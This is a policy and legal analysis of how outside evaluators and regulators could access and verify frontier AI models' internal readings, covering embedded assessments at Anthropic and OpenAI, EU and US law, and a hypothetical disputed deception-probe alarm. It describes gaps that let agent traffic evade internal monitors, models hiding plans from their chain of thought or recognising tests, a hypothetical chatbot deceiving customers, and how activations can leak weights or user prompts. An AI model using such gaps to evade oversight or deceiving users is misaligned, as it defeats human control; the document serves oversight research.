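Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can read their own models' activations, while outside evaluators have mostly had to work from prompts and replies. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few evaluators work inside the companies, with access to code, monitoring records and staff. A regulator would need at least this much access to check a company's readings of its models' internal states, so the terms of these arrangements suggest what companies would accept or resist.

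### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies the access an evaluator might have by how far it reaches into the model.

| Model access | What the evaluator can do | What this adds to testing |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts before release, sometimes read the chain of thought, and try versions without safety training or filters | Finds obvious dangers, and helps separate what a model cannot do from what it refuses to do |
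| Grey-box | See the probability of each possible next token, observe some activations, and fine-tune the model on chosen data | Gives more precise estimates from fewer runs, and brings out abilities that safety training has hidden |
| White-box | View and change all activations, compute gradients, fine-tune towards any goal, and inspect the filters directly | Allows gradient attacks, steering, and probes for deception or deliberate underperformance |

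Access to token probabilities alone can save evaluators a lot of work. Suppose a model would answer "Yes" to a dangerous question 2% of the time. An evaluator who can only sample answers needs about 3,000 runs to estimate that rate to within half a percentage point. An evaluator who can see token probabilities can read the rate from a single run. This works less well for long answers.

Charnock and colleagues define three Access Levels that combine model access, information and time. AL1 is black-box access with basic information about the model, AL2 is grey-box access with more information, and AL3 is white-box access with full internal reports and details of the training data. Access lasts at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and longer at AL3. The paper matches the levels to three standards in the EU's Code of Practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative"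 methods.

The paper leaves unclear which access level includes activations. Its general description of grey-box access includes observing them, but its detailed list for AL2 omits them, and they appear only in the list for AL3. A regulator who demanded AL2 could therefore get token probabilities but no activations. A company could also use the paper to argue that giving outsiders activations goes beyond the state of the art. Charnock and colleagues reported that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model when the paper appeared in January 2026. They relied on public information and expect the levels to change.

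### How internal readings can reveal the weights

Developers fear deep access partly because it can help someone copy the model. Much of a neural network consists of linear steps, in which the model multiplies a vector x by a table of weights to get a new vector y. Take a step with two inputs, where

y₁ = 2x₁ + 5x₂.

The gradient of y₁ shows how fast y₁ changes as each input changes. Here it is (2, 5), which are the weights. Someone who could request gradients at every such step could copy the tables row by row.

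Activations reveal the weights more slowly. If an evaluator can save both x and y, each token gives one equation for y₁, so two tokens with sufficiently different inputs reveal the 2 and the 5. With vectors of 8,000 numbers, 8,000 sufficiently different tokens, as many as eight 1,000-token conversations contain, would determine all 64 million weights in the step. Real layers also include non-linear steps, so the evaluator would need readings from the right places, and rounding would make the result less exact. Charnock and colleagues cite research on recovering internal parameters, and even weights, from this kind of access.

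An evaluator can learn part of a model's design from its token scores, without seeing any activations. A model calculates its raw scores for the next token by multiplying its final vector by a table of weights. If that vector has 8,000 entries, every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same 8,000 lists, however large the vocabulary. An evaluator can find the vector's length, which many developers keep secret, by collecting more than 8,000 lists and counting how many are linearly independent.

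A probe at one layer is much less risky, especially if the company runs it on its own servers and returns only the score. But scores can leak activations if the evaluator can submit unlimited probes. A probe with a weight of 1 on one entry and 0 on the others lets the evaluator calculate that entry from the score, so 8,000 such probes would reveal the whole vector. The company could limit the number of probes or report only whether each score passed a threshold. A rule that requires probe scores is therefore easier to defend on security grounds than one that requires "white-box access".

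### Safeguards and their cost to the evaluator

One safeguard is an API that keeps the weights on the developer's servers and lets an evaluator run certain operations on them. The evaluator can do only what the developer built the API to do, which is a serious limit if a result suggests a test that nobody planned. The evaluator also has to trust that the model behind the API is the one the developer uses.

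Remote access creates risks for the company too, because the evaluator's login details can be stolen. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys earlier that year. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. The theft would have been much more serious if the key had given access to the activations of an unreleased model.

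Secure enclaves are sealed parts of a computer where two parties can run a joint calculation without showing each other their data. An evaluator could use one to test a company's model without revealing the test questions or seeing the model's weights. However, all parties currently have to be online at the same time, and Charnock and colleagues think such tools need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large computations.

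On-site evaluation needs less new technology, because the company provides the computers, escorts visitors and checks what they take away. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, for example, its inspectors get a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems. But evaluators who cannot take data away may be unable to repeat their analysis later or let anyone else check it.

On-site evaluators also lose some secrecy, since a company that logs their activity for security can see what they are testing. The Commission's new power to have logging switched off would keep the tests private but also remove a record that could show whether an evaluator had copied something. A third party could instead hold the logs and release them only if the company suspected a leak.

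Companies can also restrict where evaluators work next. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar waiting period in their later paper, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, before AI evaluators can join a developer's competitors. They argue that evaluators might then be less likely to leak secrets than the company's own staff, who may be free to move directly to a rival. The restriction would also make the job less attractive to the few people qualified to do it.

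### Access before and shortly after release

Until 2026, evaluators usually had little time. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the Code describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A year later, Apollo had three days with Astra. A week is enough to run existing tests but rarely enough to design a new one, and evaluators would have to fit training and checking probes on an unfamiliar model around their other work.

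OpenAI and Anthropic gave two government evaluators, the UK institute and its American counterpart, the scores their safety classifiers produced and information about how the classifiers were designed. A company could use much the same arrangement to let a regulator test a probe, though classifier scores are not activations.

METR has had broader access to models that companies use internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw chain of thought. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge what the public version left out.

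### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, METR carried out what Charnock and colleagues call the first embedded assessment of an AI developer's internal systems. An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators employee-like access to the company's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents.

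The monitoring had gaps that would have been hard to see from outside. It covered agents running through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but not traffic from other tools. It also missed calls to subagents, which are copies of a model that an agent starts to do part of its work. The system could also misidentify an agent's traffic, and would then probably not monitor it. METR described this flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Simple attacks also reliably fooled the monitors.

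The exercise was small and tested only some of Anthropic's monitoring. METR's account does not mention any test of whether staff reviewed alerts quickly enough. The reported findings do not depend on reading the model's activations.

The findings still matter for internal-state monitoring, because a monitor catches nothing in traffic it never checks. If harmful cases are spread evenly across all traffic, then

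share of harmful cases caught = coverage × sensitivity.

A probe that detects 90% of the harmful cases it checks, but checks only 70% of traffic, catches 63% of all harmful cases if they are spread evenly, and fewer if they are concentrated in the unchecked 30%. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, yet it was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on the evaluations where the attack began. A regulator who receives probe scores should therefore ask for coverage figures for each kind of use, including internal tests, and have someone inside the company check them.

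A classifier that runs on the same servers as the model might avoid some of the gaps METR found, since it could score every token no matter which tool sent the request. The company would still have to apply it to all its servers and not exempt certain kinds of work.

### Two visits to OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, later carried out a similar exercise at OpenAI. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and the devices it issued them stayed there. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has fixed all those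 affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions, so readers could not tell how much was missing.

In the separate investigation of the Hugging Face incident, investigators from the same two organisations first had two days on site and ended up with six. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the main model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. About 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. The rest was far too much to read by hand, so the investigators used AI agents for much of the analysis, at a cost of about $400,000 in API credits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's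 "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, describing the output of these analysis agents as often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". A regulator given millions of activation readings would have the same problem unless it also had reliable tools for analysing them.

### The proposal for embedded assessments

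In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed replacing these short visits with a permanent arrangement. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who assess similar risks, or as senior alignment researchers. They would examine how a company monitors its internal agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether its models behave as intended throughout training and use. A company that refused a request for information would have to give a specific reason.

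The assessments would run continuously because monitoring systems change often and a report can soon be out of date. Evaluators would publish detailed findings at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding because it was embarrassing, and evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Serious problems the company left unresolved would go to its board or another oversight body and, as the system matured, to a government body.

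This would suit a rule under which companies run their own monitors and others check them. An evaluator could send test traffic through the live system, confirm that the probe scored it, and trace an alert to the person responsible for acting on it. An evaluator cannot do this reliably through an API, because the version built for outsiders may differ from the one employees use. The proposal would not give a regulator its own stream of readings, and it depends on companies inviting the evaluators in.

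On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI responded by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies later signed the voluntary White House accord, which includes a pledge to use outside auditors or evaluators.

### What the two companies have delivered

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. OpenAI followed on 16 November, signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

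| Arrangement | People and time | What the evaluators can examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Two people, three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Broad summary only, with redactions that the evaluators could not disclose |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people, continuing | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | No veto, but limited redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
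| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | No redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable |

The ban on seeing Anthropic's model architecture could limit access to activations, because a saved activation vector reveals its own length and a full set of readings reveals the number of layers, both details of the architecture. Access equal to that of Anthropic's staff might otherwise be expected to include activations, since the company's own audits use them. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. It adds that Anthropic will generally try to share architecture details when there is good reason, after internal approval. Giving evaluators probe scores instead of activations would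 avoid much of this difficulty. The ban on customer data is harder to work around, because it would prevent METR from checking a probe's alarms against the customer conversations that set them off.

Anthropic offers most evaluators less access than it gives METR. It is developing three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

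At OpenAI, Goodfire has the job closest to internal-state monitoring. OpenAI announced that Goodfire's researchers will "analyze model internals" to monitor and debug training runs (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). This appears to be the kind of access that, as of January, no outsider had piloted on a closed model. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. A regulator could learn from it whether such access is practical, but should not treat it as an independent audit.

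Apollo will test four claims, including that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt by a model to subvert its developers. A model can leave its plan out of its chain of thought, so its activations would be a natural second check. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

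Several researchers say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones points to a footnote in which OpenAI admits that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

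The critics are right about the promise, since an employee who needed approval to talk to most colleagues would not have ordinary employee access. Still, by the end of November 2026 outsiders had more access to both companies than a year earlier. The companies granted this access voluntarily and set most of the terms, so they could also reduce it.

METR's other recent work at Anthropic shows how redactions can weaken a report even when evaluators have good access. METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks to estimate how quickly the company was improving its models. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive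 and could help others go faster. A regulator bound by confidentiality could read the full version, which is one advantage of legal access over voluntary publication.

### Objections to mandatory access

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objects to an early version of the Code of Practice. The paper names no author, so it is unclear which companies are behind it. The draft Code would have required companies to give outside evaluators, on request, enough time, engineering support and computing power, and "non-restrictive" access to models. The paper says this goes far beyond current practice, in which companies choose a few assessors and bind them to strict security and confidentiality terms. It also recommends other methods, such as outside research and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws).

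The paper objects to developers monitoring models after release, on the grounds that this may intrude on users' privacy and conflict with requirements that apply to customers in highly regulated sectors. It says developers need only investigate reports from the organisations that use their models.

The privacy point is strong where a monitor reads customers' conversations, and a hospital would be right to ask who sees its patients' data. But customer reports are a poor substitute for internal readings. A hospital can report that its triage assistant missed a heart attack if someone notices, but it would not know about a warning in the model's activations because it never receives them.

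Evaluators argue that bug bounties and tests of finished models come too late. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research points out that the Hugging Face incident arose long before there was a final model to test. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, and that models may recognise when they are being tested. These are good reasons to give evaluators earlier access, but only the last supports reading activations in particular.

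Apollo Research does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the outcome. But its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that, even with access, embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if companies give their findings little weight. It proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. A company could claim, for example, that its deception probe covers all internal use and catches at least 90% of a set of unseen test cases. An evaluator could check both parts without the model's weights.

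### Too few people to do the checking

A regulator with full legal access still needs people who can use it. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code asked for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, and the recent assessments suggest that this request was reasonable. If each of the 5 to 15 companies that the Code was expected to cover had an embedded team of six, like METR's at Anthropic, the teams would need 30 to 90 people. Those people would have no time left to investigate incidents, write guidance, or supervise the chatbots and other systems that the Omnibus has transferred to the AI Office.

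The AI Office could need fewer people if it only checked monitors that companies had built. One METR employee found important gaps at Anthropic in three weeks. But that person was an expert in testing AI agents, and checking probes would require a different skill: judging whether the labelled examples were sound, whether the probe had learned a shortcut, and whether a new model version had broken it.

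Hiring outside evaluators would not quickly solve the shortage. Charnock and colleagues note that few organisations can do this work, and that embedding staff in one company takes them away from other evaluations. Demand is also growing, since Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have an independent audit every year. For METR, at least, money may be less of a constraint than people. It reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Expertise is not shared freely even within METR, since, according to Clubic, colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team is doing.

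Companies are also signing contracts with the experts a regulator would most want to hire. METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire all have agreements with OpenAI. The Commission has to take such contracts into account when it appoints experts. If it wanted to examine the activations of an OpenAI model in 2027, it would have to decide whether Goodfire, which already studies such activations for OpenAI, was independent enough to help.

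## Legal limits and standards of proof for internal readings

A regulator could lose a case that relies on an internal reading if it obtained the reading unlawfully or cannot show which model produced it. Trade secret and search laws limit what officials can demand. Data protection law can also apply, because a model computes its activations from what people type.

### Business secrets in the EU

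Article 78 is the AI Act's main rule on confidentiality. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, authorities must protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers, and must delete it as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose.

Activations could well qualify as trade secrets, since a large set of them can reveal a model's design and even its weights. Gauci (2025) argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that Article 78 therefore gives companies a way to obstruct regulators. Authorities have to meet a standard of strict necessity that the Act doesn't define, while a company can delay access just by asserting confidentiality. Gauci would give companies 30 days to justify such a claim. If they failed, the authority would be able to examine the material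 in a secure environment.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act limits what authorities may request and how they must treat what they receive, but it gives companies no right to refuse a valid request. It also lists effective inspections and audits among the interests that authorities must protect. A company could still go to court over whether a request was strictly necessary, and the model might be out of use before the case ended.

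Gauci's best support is the EU Court of Justice's February 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A credit-scoring company had refused to explain an automated decision, citing trade secrecy. The Court held that secrecy does not automatically justify refusal, and that an authority or court, not the company, must weigh the interests in each case. The case concerned an individual's rights under data protection law, not an inspection under the AI Act. But it would be odd if a company could keep more from a regulator with a duty of confidentiality than from a customer. In *High-risk AI transparency*, Söderlund (2025) calls this kind of accountability within limits of confidentiality "qualified transparency".

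For general-purpose models, the European Commission's 2026 regulation on evaluations partly addresses the problem Gauci raises. During proceedings, the Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify each claim of confidentiality, and can treat the information as non-confidential if the company misses the deadline. This rule governs who else may see the file but does not affect what the Commission itself can obtain. The regulation does not give the same power to the national authorities that check high-risk systems.

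Strict necessity is a bigger obstacle to continuous inspection than secrecy. An authority could explain why it needed one model's deception scores for a month after an update, but it would struggle to justify collecting every activation from every model indefinitely. The duty to delete data also complicates measuring drift, which requires a comparison with an older version. The authority could argue that its purpose for holding the data lasts as long as the comparison does. It would be safer to keep only the test prompts and recompute the old activations from the company's stored weights.

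### Inspections under the Fourth Amendment

In the United States, an agency may have no power to demand internal readings. *Regulatory Enforcement*, part of a 2024 report by the federal telecommunications agency NTIA, quotes a 2023 assessment that many agencies lack the authority to make companies retain models and data, or to subpoena them.

If a legislature created that power, the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches would limit it. The leading recent case is *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record details of their guests, keep the records for 90 days, and show them to any police officer on demand. An operator who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that the inspection rule was unconstitutional because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review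 a demand before they faced a penalty for refusing it.

The holding is narrow. Stanford Law School's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) explains that the city lost the power to check the register at any time without special justification. Hotels must still keep records, and officers can still issue an administrative subpoena without probable cause to suspect a violation. A review is necessary only if the hotel objects. According to the National Law Review, an officer who reasonably suspects that the operator will tamper with the register can seize it in the meantime.

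A continuous feed would give a regulator much the same power that Los Angeles lost in *Patel*. A law requiring companies to compute and keep probe scores would probably survive a challenge based on that case, as would a subpoena for last month's scores if the company could contest it first. A law that punished a company for not sending every score live would need some opportunity for review. This could be a hearing before the feed starts, covering particular probes for a fixed period. *Patel* does not settle whether one review can cover readings that don't exist yet.

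Neither a seizure nor a subpoena would produce activations unless an earlier rule had required the company to save them.

The government could argue that AI is a "closely regulated" industry, which it can inspect under looser rules. The Supreme Court had recognised only four such industries, which Constitutional Law Reporter (2015) lists as firearms dealing, liquor sales, mining and automobile junkyards. It refused to add hotels partly because running one poses no comparable inherent risk to public welfare. An AI company whose own safety reports discuss biological weapons would find it harder to claim the same. But the Court also wanted to keep the exception narrow, which makes an industry with few specific regulations a poor candidate. Even in a closely regulated industry, an inspection scheme must meet further criteria.

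*Patel* concerned hotels' rights in their own records, not their guests' privacy. If a government received readings from people's conversations with a chatbot, those users might have separate claims.

### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a U.S. Supreme Court case, Monsanto challenged a pesticide law that let the Environmental Protection Agency use one company's safety data to assess a rival's application and publish some of that data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing its data.

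The Court held that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment to the extent that state law protects them. Whether the government had taken that property depended largely on what protection the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted the data.

| Date of submission | What the law promised | Would use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing specific about confidentiality | No |
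| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets | Possibly |
| After 30 September 1978 | Only the limited protection set out in the amended law | No |

Even for the middle period, Monsanto's remedy was compensation. The Court overturned an injunction that had stopped the agency from applying the law.

A confidential inspection would cause much less harm than Monsanto alleged, because rivals would learn nothing from it. The risk of a successful claim would arise if the agency published a company's activations or gave its probes to a competitor. Congress could reduce that risk by specifying, before companies hand over any material, what the agency may do with it. A formal guarantee of complete secrecy might persuade companies to cooperate, but it would strengthen their claims if the agency later disclosed the material.

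*Monsanto* is less helpful to a regulator if the law simply orders companies to supply readings. The Court reasoned that Monsanto had submitted its later data voluntarily, in exchange for the economic advantages of registering a pesticide. An American AI developer generally doesn't need federal registration to release a model, so it could argue that it got nothing in return, though the remedy would probably still be money if it won.

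### When activations are personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, taking account of cost, time and technology. A list of 8,000 numbers may not be anonymous, because it may be possible to turn it back into text.

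*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes a theoretical result about decoder-only models, the usual design for chatbots. Under mild conditions, two different inputs never produce the same sequence of vectors at the last layer, so in principle those vectors contain all the information in the original text.

A decoder-only model computes the vector at each token from that token and the ones before it, so somebody with the weights and the stored vectors can recover a prompt one token at a time. They try each possible first token until the computed vector matches the stored one, then do the same for the second, and so on. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 1,000-token prompt takes at most 100 million guesses, which is feasible for a company that runs large models. Rounded or missing vectors would make the search harder.

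Researchers have also recovered input text from activations in practice. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) tested several methods on six language models, with inputs that included long requests for medical advice. One method trains a translation model to turn activations back into words. By contrast, *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) reports that no existing method could reliably reconstruct a prompt from a model's output, even for small models. Stored activations can therefore reveal more about what users typed than stored answers can.

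Applied to monitoring, the GDPR's definition gives different results for different data:

- Activations from a regulator's own test prompts about invented patients are not personal data.
- Activations saved with a user's account number are personal data even if nobody can recover the text, because the company knows whom they relate to.
- Without an account number, activations are personal data if someone could realistically recover text that identifies a person, such as a name next to a description of chest pains. Health information also gets extra protection.
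- A probe score linked to a user is personal data, but a monthly total for a million users normally is not.

The earlier question about mushrooms doesn't identify anyone by itself. But a company would have to reconstruct the prompts to separate vectors that identify people from those that don't, so it would be sensible to treat all the stored vectors as personal data.

Whether activations count as personal data may also depend on who holds them. A regulator that received vectors from a closed model, without its weights, might have no realistic way to recover the text. If it later obtained the weights for an evaluation, it would have a way to do so, and the vectors it already held could become personal data. This analysis applies the general definition of personal data and is not settled law on activations.

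The GDPR allows monitoring only if the company has a legal basis for it, a defined purpose and a limit on how long it keeps the data. A statute that clearly required a deception probe would supply the legal basis. Article 72 of the AI Act is a weaker basis because it allows a provider to use such a probe but doesn't require it. The company could protect users by discarding the vectors immediately after computing the probe's score, but then nobody could recheck a disputed score unless the company had kept the text.

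### Checking that a reading is genuine

Suppose a company reports that its deception probe flagged 0.1% of last month's conversations. The regulator would want to know whether the readings came from the model that customers used, and whether anyone had changed or omitted any of them. Orgad and colleagues discuss a similar problem, whether outsiders with limited access can verify that a model contains no dangerous mechanism. They call it "largely unsolved, even for public or open-weight models".

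Hardware attestation can help identify the model. When a server loads a model, a secure chip calculates a hash of the weights and the monitoring software. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes. The chip signs it with a key built in by the manufacturer, and the regulator compares it with the hash of the registered version. The regulator also sends a random number for the chip to include in its signature, so the company can't reuse an old reply. If the chip is secure, this shows what one machine loaded, but not that customers' requests went to that machine.

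Signed logs make later changes visible. If r_n is the nth reading, the software calculates

H_n = hash(H_(n−1), r_n),

so each hash depends on all the readings before it. If the company signs the latest hash and sends it to the regulator every hour, it can't rewrite last week's readings without creating a mismatch. But it could record a false score in the first place, or leave a conversation out. To detect omissions, the regulator could compare the number of log entries with a figure the company has less reason to understate, such as the number of requests it billed.

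The regulator can check the scores themselves by recomputing a sample. The company first commits to its log by sending the hash. The regulator then chooses conversations at random and runs them through the registered model. If the company falsified a share q of the scores and the regulator checks n of them, then

chance of finding at least one false score = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

If the company had falsified 1% of the scores, 300 random checks would find at least one falsified score about 95% of the time. If it had falsified only one in 10,000, 300 checks would find one about 3% of the time, and the regulator would need about 30,000 checks for a 95% chance. Random checks can therefore expose widespread cheating but are unlikely to catch a single suppressed alarm. They also require the company to keep users' conversations, which creates privacy problems.

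Recomputing a reading honestly will not always give the same number. Computers round as they calculate, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and the same chip may change the order when it handles more requests at once.

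Honest runs of the same model can differ slightly, so the regulator has to allow a tolerance. It should compare scores rather than alarms, because if the alarm threshold is 0.5, a harmless difference between 0.499 and 0.501 would change the result. It should also feed the recorded answer back into the model instead of generating a new one, because a tiny difference can change one word, after which the two answers may have little in common. A company could hide small changes within the tolerance, so the regulator should set it by measuring how much honest runs differ on the hardware in use.

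### Models that other people run

A developer that publishes a model's weights usually has no readings from copies that other people run. Suppose a French company publishes a model, and a hosting firm in Oregon runs it for a Dutch clinic. The activations exist only on the host's computers. The developer may not know about the host or the clinic and can't make either report anything, so a duty on the developer would cover only the copies it runs itself.

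The Commission's access power has the same gap, because Article 92 requires the model's provider to give access. The Commission hardly needs that power for an open model, since it can download the weights and run its own prompts. But doing so doesn't give it readings from real use or from versions that others have fine-tuned privately. The developer could publish a probe with the weights, but a host could leave it out, and fine-tuning could make it unreliable.

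Lawmakers could instead put the duty on whoever runs the model. The AI Act already comes close to this for high-risk systems. If the Dutch clinic builds its own triage assistant from the open model, the clinic is the provider and has to monitor the assistant. It could run the model on its own computers and save the activations, which the hospital renting a closed model can't do. A wider duty on hosting firms would cover many other uses, but some of these firms rent out computers without knowing which models their customers run. That duty would not cover anyone who runs a model on their own machine.

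### What a record can prove

A genuine reading can still fail to establish anything of legal significance. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) proposes a test for when an AI system's records can be used to answer a yes-or-no question about particular events. The record must contain both a label that places the event in the relevant legal category and the relation on which the answer depends, such as where information came from or who had authority at the time.

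In one of Janssen's examples, an AI agent at a bank reads confidential information about a deal, and a second agent sends a message to the trading desk. The bank allows both actions. A breach occurs only if the message contained information derived from the deal. A log that lists the two actions and their times can't establish whether it did, even if nobody has tampered with the log. The log would also have to show that the source was confidential, that the trading desk was not supposed to receive the information, and that the information passed from the source to the desk.

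The test sets a minimum, and a record that meets it can still be incomplete or false. Janssen excludes questions about general tendencies, such as whether a system is fair or robust, and says the test doesn't capture a model's internal states unless someone has instrumented them.

A probe is a form of instrumentation, but a score of 0.93 for "deception" doesn't satisfy the test by itself. The label is based on the examples used to train the probe and may not match any legal definition. The score also doesn't identify which statement was false, who relied on it, or what happened as a result. In Janssen's terms, such a record can raise a suspicion but not establish a finding.

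This is one author's proposal, and no authority has to follow it. Its central claim is close to a truism, since a record can't prove a fact that depends on information it lacks. Janssen acknowledges that the test would be trivial if the records companies already keep contained the necessary information. A planned experiment would give three panels of experts different versions of the same records and compare their answers, but the July 2026 report has no results. The test is still a useful checklist for deciding what to log.

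### A disputed alarm

Suppose a company sells a customer-service chatbot based on its own general-purpose model, one of the most capable on the market, and runs a deception probe on every conversation. After an update in March, the share of conversations that the probe flags rises from 0.1% to 0.4%. Reviewers read 200 of the flagged conversations and find nothing unusual. The AI Office learns of the increase, and the company says the update broke the probe.

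A count of 4,000 alarms from a deception probe can't show whether the AI system was deceptive, because the probe would produce the same count without any deception if its false alarm rate had quadrupled.

| Step | What the Commission needs | Could it rest on the disputed reading alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | A stated purpose and a need to assess compliance | Yes |
| Evaluation of the model | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | Probably |
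| Urgent interim measures | An apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage | Very unlikely |
| Fine for breaching a duty | Proof that the company broke the law intentionally or negligently | No |

The AI Act doesn't prohibit any internal state. Its ban on deceptive techniques applies where a system distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Providers of the most capable models also have to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission could therefore try to prove that a chatbot harmfully deceived people, or that its provider neglected a systemic risk. To prove neglect, it would have to explain why the risk was large-scale and not just a problem for some customers.

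The reading is better evidence of what the company knew than of what the model did. If engineers saw the alarms quadruple and never retested the probe, their messages might support a finding of negligence even if the probe later turned out to be faulty. The Commission would still have to show that the law required an investigation.

The AI Office should begin by asking for the probe's training examples, its error rates on both versions of the model, and any record of an investigation. Before requesting access to the model, it can also hold a "structured dialogue" under Article 92 about the company's internal tests and safeguards. A convincing retest could settle the matter before access is needed.

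If the dispute continued, independent experts could run 10,000 ordinary conversations through both versions, using only those in which the chatbot's answers were demonstrably correct. A false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 10 alarms, and a rate of 0.4% about 40. If the new version produced 40 and the old one 10, the company would probably be right about the probe. With only 1,000 conversations, the expected numbers would be 1 and 4, too close to distinguish reliably.

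If both versions produced about 10, the company's explanation would look weak, but this would not prove deception, because customers might have begun asking about different things. The experts would have to check the flagged answers against facts that the reviewers had not seen.

Suppose they compare the 200 flagged conversations with the hidden instructions a retailer gave the chatbot. In 60 of them, the chatbot told customers they couldn't cancel a subscription, although its instructions explained how. Each answer had looked like ordinary customer service. The Commission now has false statements, evidence that the model had the correct information, and payment records showing which customers stayed subscribed. This evidence comes much closer to passing Janssen's test, and most of it is text that anyone can read. The company could still argue that the model made a mistake. A retested probe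 could then be useful supporting evidence, especially if changing the activations it detects also changed the answers.

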